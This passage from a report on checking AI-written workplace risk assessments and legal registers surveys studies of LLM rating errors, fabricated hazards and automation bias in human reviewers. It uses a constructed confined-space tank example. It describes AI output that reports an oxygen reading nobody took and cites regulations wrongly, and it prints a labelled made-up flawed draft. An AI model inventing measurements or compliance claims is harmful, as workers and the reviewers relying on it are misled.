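Wu and colleagues also asked the nine models to rate the risk. In the car industry, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these three ratings into a class. The lowest, QM, requires only normal quality management, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures. Workplace risk assessments usually multiply severity by likelihood instead, but in both methods one wrong rating makes the final result wrong.

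The researchers scored the classes with a measure called macro-F1. For each class, they first calculate precision (how many of the cases that the model put in the class belong there) and recall (how many of the cases that belong there the model found). They combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 jobs are low risk, the rest are medium or high, and a tool rates every job as low. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for low risk and 0 for both medium and high, so its macro-F1 is 0.32. For safety, macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy because the tool needs to recognise the rare high-risk jobs.

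GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1 in the test, 0.261, and chose the correct class in 42% of cases. A simple set of rules with no LLM scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The models put 15% of the cases that belonged in class A, B or C into QM when they answered from examples alone, and 41% when they were also asked to reason step by step before answering. The same change raised one Qwen model's share of correct classes from 24% to 53%, probably because QM is very common in the data. So a tool can become more accurate on average while missing more of the dangerous cases. Reviewers also shouldn't trust a rating more because it comes with written reasoning.

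Models can also overrate risks. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers put this case in class B, but the model put it in class D because it underestimated the driver's chance of stopping.

These results cover only one kind of fault in cars, so the numbers don't apply to workplaces, but the general pattern appears elsewhere. According to Siddique, a study of product risk by Collier and colleagues found that LLMs are good at thinking of hazards creatively but weak at rating risks numerically.

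On the building sites, GPT-4o mostly rated the risk too low. The experts gave one crane scene an average risk score of 0.81, partly because the hook could fail or a wooden support could slip. GPT-4o gave it 0.3. In a scene with a concrete pump, the experts noticed workers without helmets or gloves in the area where the pump's arm moves, and worried that the arm itself might fail. GPT-4o's response mentioned the workers' high-visibility vests and the fencing, and again gave a score of 0.3. La Fata and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much weight to protective equipment and a tidy site.

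The experts didn't always agree with each other either. They gave one real site three high ratings and one low rating. A reviewer who disagrees with an AI's rating should be able to explain her own, because human ratings can also be wrong.

### Weak or generic controls

An AI draft can identify a hazard correctly and still recommend the wrong response. In Iqbal's test, GPT-4o always recognised when a single reading was over its limit, but scored 0.283 out of 1 for its recommended responses. On the same situations, Gemini scored 0.769 and Llama 0.076. An employer therefore can't infer from a good hazard list that the controls are good.

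Another common fault is relying on instructions to control hazards. Lee and colleagues found that the AI's HAZOP worksheets relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Safety practitioners generally prefer to remove the hazard or put a physical barrier in the way, because a procedure only works if people follow it every time. For the tank, disconnecting a pipe and fitting a blank plate to it is much safer than telling the crew to check that the valve is shut.

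AI-generated risk assessments tend to recommend procedures rather than physical controls, probably because procedures are easy to write without seeing the site. "Train workers in safe operation" fits any plant, whereas recommending a blank plate requires information that the site has a pipe. Published assessments also contain many general phrases, because people often write them for several workplaces at once.

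### Invented facts

Orooje and colleagues classed a hazard named by a model as a hallucination if nothing visible in the photograph supported it. For instance, a model might report a fall hazard because the photograph showed scaffolding, even though the platform had proper guardrails. With a plain request, the share of named hazards that were hallucinations ranged from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62% for LLaVA-1.6, an open model.

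They then tried several ways to reduce the errors. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4V.

| Method | Claims with no visible support | Real hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to list hazards | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Structured request that demands visible evidence | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| Plain request, then a second check by the model against the photograph | 18.5% | 70.6% |
| Full system, with similar labelled photographs and a checklist of conditions | 6.1% | 89.6% |

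Writing a better request improves the output and takes almost no extra effort, which supports the view that reviewers and users benefit from AI-specific training. It is puzzling that the second check increased the number of real hazards found, since it could only delete claims. Either the model didn't follow its instructions or the two tests started from different drafts.

After the full system had confirmed the hazards, only 1.0% of its claims lacked support. The share rose to 6.1% when it looked up regulations and wrote the final report, because the writing introduced new claims. A reviewer who has checked the AI's notes should therefore also read the final report.

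Requiring visible evidence would be dangerous in the case of the tank, because a lack of oxygen can't be seen in a photograph. Reviewers need to treat unproven hazards differently from invented facts. If a gas listed as a hazard in the draft hasn't been measured, the right response is to measure it. The reviewer should ask for the record when the draft includes a claim that somebody has already measured the gas.

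### How well the results apply to current tools

GPT-4V and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI has replaced both with much better models. The photograph, sensor and HAZOP studies mostly used models of that age or slightly newer, so today's tools may well miss fewer hazards. The nine models in the car study, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much more recent and still rated risks badly, so it is hard to blame wrong ratings on old models.

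None of these studies had safety practitioners compare a complete AI-written risk assessment with the workplace it described. An employer can fill part of this gap with its own tests, using the simple design in *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a pilot study of eight models. Each of the study's twelve requests contains a hidden hazard that follows from the stated facts, and a model gets credit only if it mentions the hazard without a hint. If it doesn't, the researchers ask once, in neutral words, whether anything could be unsafe. For the tank, the employer could write a request that mentions rust and six months without use, then check whether the tool warns of low oxygen.

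### A constructed assessment of the tank

The following draft is a made-up example, not AI output, written to show all five types of error. In the example, the tank is indoors and has rusty walls. The crew last opened it six months ago, and a pipe still connects it to another tank that is in use. Nobody has tested the air.

The draft begins: "Tank 4 stands in an open yard, so vapour will disperse. Oxygen measured at 20.9% before entry." It then lists four hazards and rates the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 5.

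| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fire from solvent vapour | 1 × 3 = 3 (low) | Ensure adequate ventilation |
| Breathing in solvent vapour | 2 × 3 = 6 (medium) | Dust mask and gloves |
| Slipping on wet surfaces | 3 × 2 = 6 (medium) | Suitable footwear |
| Worker collapses in the tank | 1 × 5 = 5 (low) | Call the emergency services |

The oxygen reading is an invented fact. It looks right because 20.9% is the normal level and a real assessment would often include an oxygen reading. The reviewer can expose it by asking who took the reading, when and with which instrument.

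Placing the tank in an open yard is a context error that anyone who visits the site will notice at once. The error affects the fire rating, because vapour disperses much more slowly in a building than outdoors. An explosion with somebody in the tank would probably kill them, so the severity should be 5. If the crew tells the reviewer that they plan to use an ordinary lamp, she might raise the likelihood to 3. The score would then rise from 3 to 15, and the job couldn't go ahead as planned.

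Three of the controls are inadequate. "Ensure adequate ventilation" doesn't specify a fan, an airflow or how long to run it. A dust mask doesn't stop vapour, and the solvent's safety data sheet should name the right protection. Calling the emergency services is not a rescue plan, because an unconscious worker without oxygen may die before they arrive.

The draft leaves out low oxygen from rusting, vapour from the connected pipe, and the question of whether the crew could clean the tank from outside. The invented oxygen reading makes the first hazard even harder to find, because a reviewer who thinks of oxygen will see a normal result and may conclude that somebody has dealt with it. She needs to know that rusting uses up oxygen and that an LLM can report a result for a test that never took place.

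Finding most of these faults takes ordinary safety competence and a site visit, which supports the view that existing competence matters most. AI-specific knowledge is also important for catching the invented reading, because few advisers would suspect a colleague of making one up. An adviser who listed the hazards at the tank before opening the draft would have the best chance of noticing the ones missing from it.

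The table shows what each type of error requires of the reviewer. The causes are partly inferred from how LLMs work, because the studies mostly measured errors without testing why they occurred.

| Error type | Why the model makes it | What the reviewer must know | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | It lacks facts about the site, or considers each hazard separately | How this kind of work injures people, including through hazards they can't see | Site visit with her own list, talking to workers, accident records, and exposure data for combined effects |
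| Wrong context | It fills gaps with details that are typical of its training text | The location, layout, condition and history of this workplace | Site visit, up-to-date drawings, and talking to workers about how they do the job |
| Wrong rating | It writes a plausible score without measurements, or misjudges how easily people could avoid harm | How likely and severe the harm is, and how the employer's rating scale works | Exposure data, accident records, and a rating she makes before reading the AI's |
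| Weak or generic control | General advice and procedures fit almost any site, so they are common in its training text | Which controls work against this hazard, and which depend on people following instructions | Asking workers how they would carry out the control, then checking the safety data sheet or official guidance |
| Invented fact | It continues the usual pattern of such documents, whether or not anyone has supplied the fact | What information the tool had, and that it can state results nobody has measured | The original test record or other source, and a new measurement if there is none |

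## What a reviewer of an AI-generated legal register must know

A legal register is easier to check than a hazard list in one respect, because every law has an official text. Anyone can read the Confined Spaces Regulations online for free, while there is no published list of the correct hazards for a particular tank. The reviewer still has to find the right version of the law, understand it and decide whether it applies to the site. She also has to notice if the AI left out a law, and reading the laws it listed won't help with that.

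### How an organisation builds and keeps a register

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 45001 requires an organisation to find the current legal requirements that apply to its hazards and risks, work out how they apply, and keep its records of them up to date. Clause 9.1.2 requires it to decide how often to evaluate its compliance, carry out those evaluations, act on any failings and keep the results. Both clauses also cover "other requirements" that the organisation has accepted, such as a customer's safety rules.

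AI can make mistakes at every step of building and maintaining a legal register. The steps are listing the organisation's sites and what people do there, finding the laws that apply, working out each duty, recording how the organisation meets it, and updating the register when the law or the work changes.

If nobody tells the AI where the confined space is, it may use another country's law, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the wording. The *Confined Spaces Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1999* forbid unnecessary entry in almost the same words as the British regulations. The Isle of Man Government's *Draft Confined Spaces Regulations 2025*, published as a proposal that year, also use almost the same words. An AI that copied from the draft could present a proposal as law.

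Working out a duty often means reading several provisions together. *BifrostRAG* (2025) describes how US construction safety rules depend on each other through exceptions, conditions and overlapping duties. In heavy rain, for example, a foreman at an excavation has to follow one paragraph on inspections and another on water. An AI could summarise one of these paragraphs correctly but leave out the other.

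An amendment can also add an exemption. *The Health and Safety (Enforcing Authority) Regulations 1998* help determine whether HSE or the local council enforces safety law at a workplace. Since April 2014, an added regulation has excluded nuclear sites, so an AI working from the original text could name the wrong regulator for a tank at a nuclear power station.

In the EHS Today article *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, Rick Tobin, who runs a safety training company, warns that AI may make similar errors, such as combining old and new rules or inventing a refresher training interval because similar topics have one. He gives no data. Michigan Tech's slides cite his article and repeat parts of it, so the two aren't independent accounts.

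### Keeping the register current

Some changes in the law are easy to miss. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a test of LLMs on changing law, includes cases where a correction notice alters a threshold and others where a new law implicitly replaces an old one. *NitiBench+* (2026) rechecked a set of Thai legal questions two years after it was compiled and found that 2.3% of the citations were out of date. At that rate, a register with 200 provisions would have about five outdated ones after two years. British safety law may change faster or slower, but the reviewer would still have to check many correct entries to find the few wrong ones.

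An employer might hope to give this tedious check to a second AI. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the idea on internet technical standards. Four models had to decide whether an answer cited a document that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some tests also a line from a record of replacements. When the record wrongly listed the old document as still in force, the models mostly believed it:

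| Model | Outdated citations caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, but false alarms also returned. The test used technical standards, so the figures don't carry over to legislation. They suggest, though, that an AI checker relying on an incomplete list of amendments will tend to pass outdated laws whose amendments are missing from the list.

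Better official data could help. In 2026/27, HSE plans to work with the Department for Business and Trade on a pilot of the Open Regulation Document Standard, a common set of metadata (machine-readable labels) for online documents. HSE will apply it to a sample of its guidance so that businesses can import the guidance into their own systems and stay up to date more easily. The pilot does not cover the regulations themselves, and even with labelled documents, an employer would still have to judge whether, for example, its tank is a confined space.

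### How well AI does legal research

The best-known early test, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University, found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products have changed since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools on a task much closer to compiling a register. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular US states have particular rules on unemployment insurance, and compared the answers with a list that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling. Some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA, a research tool.

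| Tool | Correct answers | Share of listed rules it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Lexis+ AI gave more correct answers than Westlaw AI, but it would produce a worse first draft of a register because it missed 71% of the rules. A reviewer can find and delete the irrelevant laws in a Westlaw list by reading it, but she can't find missing laws that way.

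The scope of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A company with sites in several countries would probably do better to ask about one country at a time.

STARA searched only statutes, so it missed some rules that a few states had put in regulations or official policy. This would be a serious fault in Britain, where most detailed safety law is in regulations.

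STARA also gave 181 "yes" answers that the government's list contradicted. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of these answers were correct and the lawyers had missed the rules. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't correct all of the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with theirs.

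Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is more favourable to commercial products. On 200 US legal research questions, three legal AI tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The lawyers lost some marks for short answers. At least one participating company is a Vals AI customer, and vendors could withdraw before publication. The questions also stated which jurisdiction to search, so they did not test one of the main ways to get a register wrong. Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction. Even so, a safety adviser with no legal training might well do worse than those lawyers, so an AI draft could improve on what she would write alone.

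AI models are particularly weak on recent amendments. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' training ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases from memory, 47% with web search and 83% when a tool gave it only the versions in force on the relevant date. Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so 40% is no better than guessing. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from memory or with web search. Newer models will have those amendments in their training data, but they will have the same problem with laws passed after their own training.

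None of these tests involved compiling a register for a real workplace. *LLM-based HSE Compliance Assessment* (2025) is closer in subject, since it draws on safety regulations, court cases and exams. But its multiple-choice questions offer the right answer as an option, so they can't show whether an AI would have left a law out.

### What the High Court expects of lawyers

The High Court's June 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two English cases in which false material had reached a court and lawyers had used AI, or the court suspected they had. The judges said freely available tools such as ChatGPT can't do reliable legal research. Lawyers who use them have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, including the government's legislation database, before relying on them. The duty also covers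 lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

One of the errors would be easy to repeat in a legal register. A barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews a homelessness decision, but the section uses the word "may". The barrister also cited a nonexistent case under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. A reviewer who checked only that the section and the reference number existed would have missed both errors.

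The judgment concerns lawyers, who have duties to the court that safety advisers don't, so it doesn't set a legal standard for registers. An adviser can still sensibly copy the method of opening the official text and comparing the words. The court also quoted guidance for judges, which calls AI "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify independently".

Regulators, as well as courts, have objected to unchecked AI output. According to EHS Today, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write procedures and specifications without reviewing them for accuracy and compliance.

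### One entry, from AI draft to official text

Here is a made-up AI entry for the tank: "Confined Spaces Regulations 1997, regulation 7. Applies to tanks above 5 cubic metres. The employer must issue its employees with a permit to work, hold a rescue drill every six months and call the emergency services if anyone collapses. In force. Compliant."

The reviewer opens the revised version of *The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997* on the government's website and goes through the entry.

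| In the draft | What the reviewer finds | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 7 | Regulation 7 provides a defence in court. Rescue is in regulation 5. | Regulation 5 |
| In force | The regulations took effect on January 28, 1998. The marked amendments concern diving. | In force, with the date she checked |
| Tanks above 5 cubic metres | There is no size limit. A space counts if its enclosed nature creates a foreseeable risk, such as fire or a lack of oxygen. | Applies to tank 4 because of residue, solvent vapour and rust |
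| Employees | Regulation 3 also covers other people's work, as far as it is within the employer's control. | Own staff and the contractor's crew |
| Permit to work | The regulations don't mention permits. | A company control, part of the safe system of work |
| Drill every six months | The regulations set no interval. | Nothing, unless the company has its own rule |
| Call the emergency services | Nobody may enter until there are rescue arrangements for that particular space. | The actual duty, with a link to tank 4's rescue plan |
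| Compliant | Nobody has supplied any evidence. | Not confirmed until someone checks the plan and equipment |

The wrong regulation number may have come from the Isle of Man draft, where emergency arrangements are in regulation 7. The official page can also mislead, because it ends with an explanatory note that isn't part of the law. The note places the definition of a confined space in regulation 2 instead of regulation 1, and refers to diving regulations from 1981, although the amended text refers to those from 1997. An AI could copy these errors and link to a genuine government page as its source.

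Regulation 2 excludes a ship's crew doing normal work on board, places below ground in a mine, and certain diving projects, none of which applies to a factory tank. HSE can also exempt particular employers or types of space by certificate, so the reviewer should ask whether the company has one.

Guidance is easy to mistake for law because HSE often prints them together. HSE states in its confined spaces booklet that following the guidance is "not compulsory unless specifically stated". The same booklet also contains an Approved Code of Practice, and an employer that departs from the code may have to prove in court that it complied with the law in some other way. The register can include law, approved codes and guidance, as long as each entry is labelled correctly.

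Even a regulator's summary can leave out details that a legal register needs. HSE's *Legislation* page on confined spaces states that the regulations apply where "the assessment identifies risks of serious injury". The regulations themselves apply where such a risk is reasonably foreseeable, even if the assessment missed it. An employer whose AI-written assessment missed the lack of oxygen in a rusty tank could read the summary and wrongly conclude that the regulations don't apply.

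### How to find a law that the AI left out

Suppose the AI's register for the tank job lists the Confined Spaces Regulations and the regulations on managing safety, hazardous substances and work equipment. The reviewer checks all four as carefully as she did the entry above and finds that they exist, are in force and apply. But the register omits the Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002, which deal with fire and explosion. She cannot find this omission by checking the four entries, because they can all be correct while a fifth is missing.

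The reviewer needs a list to check the register against, and it must not come from the draft. The most useful is a list of what people do on the site, made with the workers. If it includes "uses flammable solvent in an enclosed tank" and nothing in the register covers explosions, she knows to look for missing law on explosions.

She can also go through an official index, such as HSE's *Statutory Instruments owned and enforced by HSE/local authorities*, which has existed since 2006 and which HSE updates regularly. HSE also has a companion list of its Acts, and its *Legislation* section has pages on forthcoming regulations and on repeals and amendments. These indexes leave out law that other bodies are responsible for, such as the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 in England and Wales, which fire and rescue authorities mostly enforce.

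A register that someone else compiled independently can reveal more gaps, as STARA's answers did for the government lawyers. It also gives a rough idea of how many laws are missing from both. Suppose the AI lists 40 relevant laws, a consultant lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The AI found 24 of the consultant's 30, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the relevant laws, there must be 50 in total:

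40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the two lists contain 46 different laws, so about four are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the AI and the consultant don't tend to miss the same laws. Two lists from the same AI would miss many of the same laws, so the estimate would make the register look more complete than it is.

The reviewer should make her activity list before she opens the draft, for the same reason she should write down the tank's hazards first.

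### What the reviewer must be able to do

Reading legislation takes some practice, because small phrases change a duty. Under regulation 4, the employer must provide a safe system of work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulation 5 has no such limit on the duty to have rescue arrangements in place before anyone enters. If an AI added the phrase to regulation 5, the sentence would sound normal, and the employer might think it could skip the rescue arrangements when they were too expensive. The reviewer also has to look up definitions and follow cross-references.

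The reviewer must be able to check when a law takes effect and whether it has been amended. A law can exist before it applies, as with the EU's oversight rules for high-risk AI, and different parts can start on different dates. The British legislation website provides the original and revised texts, and shows whether there are known changes that the revised text doesn't yet include. If she uses AI for this check, she should give it the official version for the right date rather than rely on its memory or a general web search.

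To judge whether a law applies, a reviewer needs legal skill and must also know the site in detail or work with someone who does. A lawyer who had never seen the site might not know that a tank is rusty, that a contractor cleans it or that a pipe still connects it to another tank.

The reviewer should ask a lawyer when a law's wording is clear but its effect on the company isn't. For example, when a contractor's crew is working in a tank, it may be hard to decide which matters are within the employer's control. Other good reasons to ask are a site in a country whose law she doesn't know, two laws that seem to conflict, a claimed exemption that would remove a safety duty, and a letter from a regulator. Her notes on which versions of the law she read and which facts she checked will save the lawyer time.

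## How often competent reviewers catch AI errors

Nobody yet knows what share of the errors in AI drafts a competent safety practitioner catches. A limited literature search found no experiment in which safety practitioners or engineers looked for errors in AI output, although one may exist. The best evidence comes from studies of other people who check automated advice, including pilots, doctors, teachers and online workers. It suggests that expertise helps, but that experts still miss errors they know enough to catch.

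### Experts and automation before LLMs

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems and decision aids. They found that experts as well as novices showed automation bias and complacency (monitoring a system too little because it usually works).

They explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Someone with several tasks has to divide her attention between them, and she may give less to a system that has been working well. Complacency therefore appears when other work competes with monitoring. Automation bias occurs when people pay too little attention to evidence that contradicts the aid.

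This would explain how an adviser with fifty drafts to check could miss an oxygen hazard that she knows all about.

People are also poor at predicting how they will behave. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes flight simulator research in which pilots had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but shut it down when the alert came. An adviser's assurance that she always checks AI drafts properly is therefore weak evidence that she does.

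Stein also cites systematic reviews that found experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both commission and omission errors. Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem either. In one experiment he cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

Automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and people's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so there is no single catch rate.

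### Checking values from emissions reports

The task in the largest recent experiment resembles checking the facts in a draft against a source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 US residents ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, basing the wrong ones on the kinds of mistakes LLMs had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

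| Error in the value | What the participant had to do | Share who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare the number with the table | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | Check the row and column | About 77% |
| Value that broke the rules on what counts | Understand the rules and apply them | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but most people still missed the error that depended on understanding them. In one table, the AI's value was correct, but only 21% accepted it. Seeing that it was correct required knowing two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity.

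In a legal register, a wrong regulation number is like the wrong digits, and a claim that a regulation applies to the tank when it doesn't is like the broken rule. The results therefore support the view that a reviewer has to know the subject. They can't show how much that knowledge would raise the 31%, because Beck and colleagues tested online workers and had no group of experts to compare them with. The study also had no group that worked without the AI's values.

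The experiment offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best on a task some found too hard. If the second explanation is right, paying an adviser more would not help her spot a hazard she doesn't understand.

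Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer values and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2026) mentions the increase in missed errors but not the decrease in wrongly rejected values. Missed errors probably matter more for a safety adviser, because approving a draft takes only a signature, while rejecting it may mean an afternoon of rewriting.

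Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

### Teachers correcting a wrong score

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on grading, a task from their own profession. Each teacher received one student exercise, a list marking its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The proposed score was always wrong, because each exercise had either four right answers and deserved 8 or one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the rest that an algorithm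 had. The teachers then gave their own score.

A teacher who left the score at 5 would be 3 points away from the fair score. The average distances were:

| Fair score | Proposed score | Distance when a colleague gave it | Distance when an algorithm gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the score came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance when the score was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too generous, the stated source made no significant difference.

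The 22% measures only the effect of telling people that the score came from an algorithm, not how often they detected errors. The distances themselves may be more worrying for anyone who relies on existing competence, because teachers who could work out the fair score by counting right answers removed only about half of the error on average when the score was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. Some of the remaining distance may have been deliberate, as several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they grade.

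The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was close to zero for teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science subjects or felt less confident with technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. Megalokonomou, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), calls the result for the most educated and confident teachers "counterintuitive and concerning". However, the estimates for some groups overlap, and the paper advises caution in comparing them. The result is still a good reason not to make someone a reviewer just because they are comfortable with AI.

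### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the largest body of controlled research on this problem. In a randomised study across 13 US states, which Stein summarises, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation of the AI's advice didn't significantly reduce the harm.

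A rough calculation shows when such an aid stops being useful. Using the smaller benefit, the gains and losses cancel out when the share of bad advice is:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20

If less than about a fifth of the advice was bad, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the AI than without it. But that average gives every mistake equal weight, and for work in a tank, the harm from missing an oxygen hazard far outweighs the benefit of describing several slip hazards well.

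Other studies compared clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer. According to Stein, the clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one between 6% and 11% of the time. This is probably the clearest evidence against relying on competence alone, because these clinicians had already reached the right answer. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately gave them wrong computer interpretations.

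DHInsights reports on research from the University of the Basque Country in which an AI wrongly classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but doctors didn't notice that it was useless. Their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier experiment. Medical knowledge may not have helped much, because the treatment's uselessness showed only in the recovery rates.

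*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes clinicians as fairly resilient to AI errors. But they deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds, which supports having the safety adviser list the hazards before seeing the AI's output.

### Errors of omission

Most of these experiments mainly test commission errors, because the participant sees a number, a score or a diagnosis and has to decide whether it is wrong. Omission errors matter at least as much in hazard identification, and a catch rate of 82% for wrong digits does not show how many people would notice that rust is missing from a list of hazards.

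Researchers can test separately how people respond to incorrect advice and to missing advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compared the two the first time an aid failed, after people had repeatedly seen it work. A similar experiment for safety work would give advisers several good draft assessments and then a faulty one. Some advisers would get a draft that recommends a dust mask against vapour, and others a draft that leaves out a hazard.

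A cockpit alarm that fails to sound is easier to catch than a hazard missing from a list. The pilot can still see the problem on another instrument, but a reviewer at her desk can't check the oxygen level in a tank unless someone has gone there and measured it.

Reviewers probably catch omissions less often than commission errors, but the rate likely depends on which hazard is missing. A specialist in confined spaces asks about oxygen out of habit and might notice immediately if the AI output omits it. She could more easily overlook vapour from a pipe to a neighbouring tank, because that hazard depends on the site's layout.

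### When reviewers improve on the AI, and when they trust it too little

Competent reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. In three of the nine, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. The survey's totals are inconsistent, since it divides the nine studies into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. A dozen or so studies are also too few to settle the question, but they suggest that results from online workers exaggerate how often an experienced adviser would be misled.

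Good advice also helps professionals. Stein cites a randomised trial on chest pain in which GPT-4's advice raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

An AI that misses many hazards can still be useful if it misses different ones from the reviewer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this argument without testing it. If an adviser overlooks four hazards and the AI lists two of them, catching those two could save someone's life, even if the AI's list is poor overall. The paper assumes that the AI's errors are largely unrelated to lapses in human attention, which is much more plausible if the adviser makes her own list first.

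Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information, which made agreement between the two look more convincing than it was. An adviser would make the second mistake if she took an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both had judged the tank from the same photograph.

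Contextual information that the AI lacked did help the radiologists. For the tank, this would include how long it has been shut and what the crew plans to use for light. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to both. That is hardly an option for a tank assessment, because the employer needs a competent person and an LLM can't inspect the site.

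*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. LLM drafts nearly always sound confident, so an adviser could skim the sections that look routine and then delete an unfamiliar hazard because she trusts her own experience more.

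Deleting a correct item from an AI's hazard list can be as dangerous as failing to notice a missing one. If the AI lists low oxygen and an adviser from an office background deletes it because the tank has a large hatch, the crew gets the same incomplete assessment as if the AI had left it out. An employer who looks only at how often reviewers change AI drafts could mistake the deletion for careful checking.

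### How far the results apply to safety work

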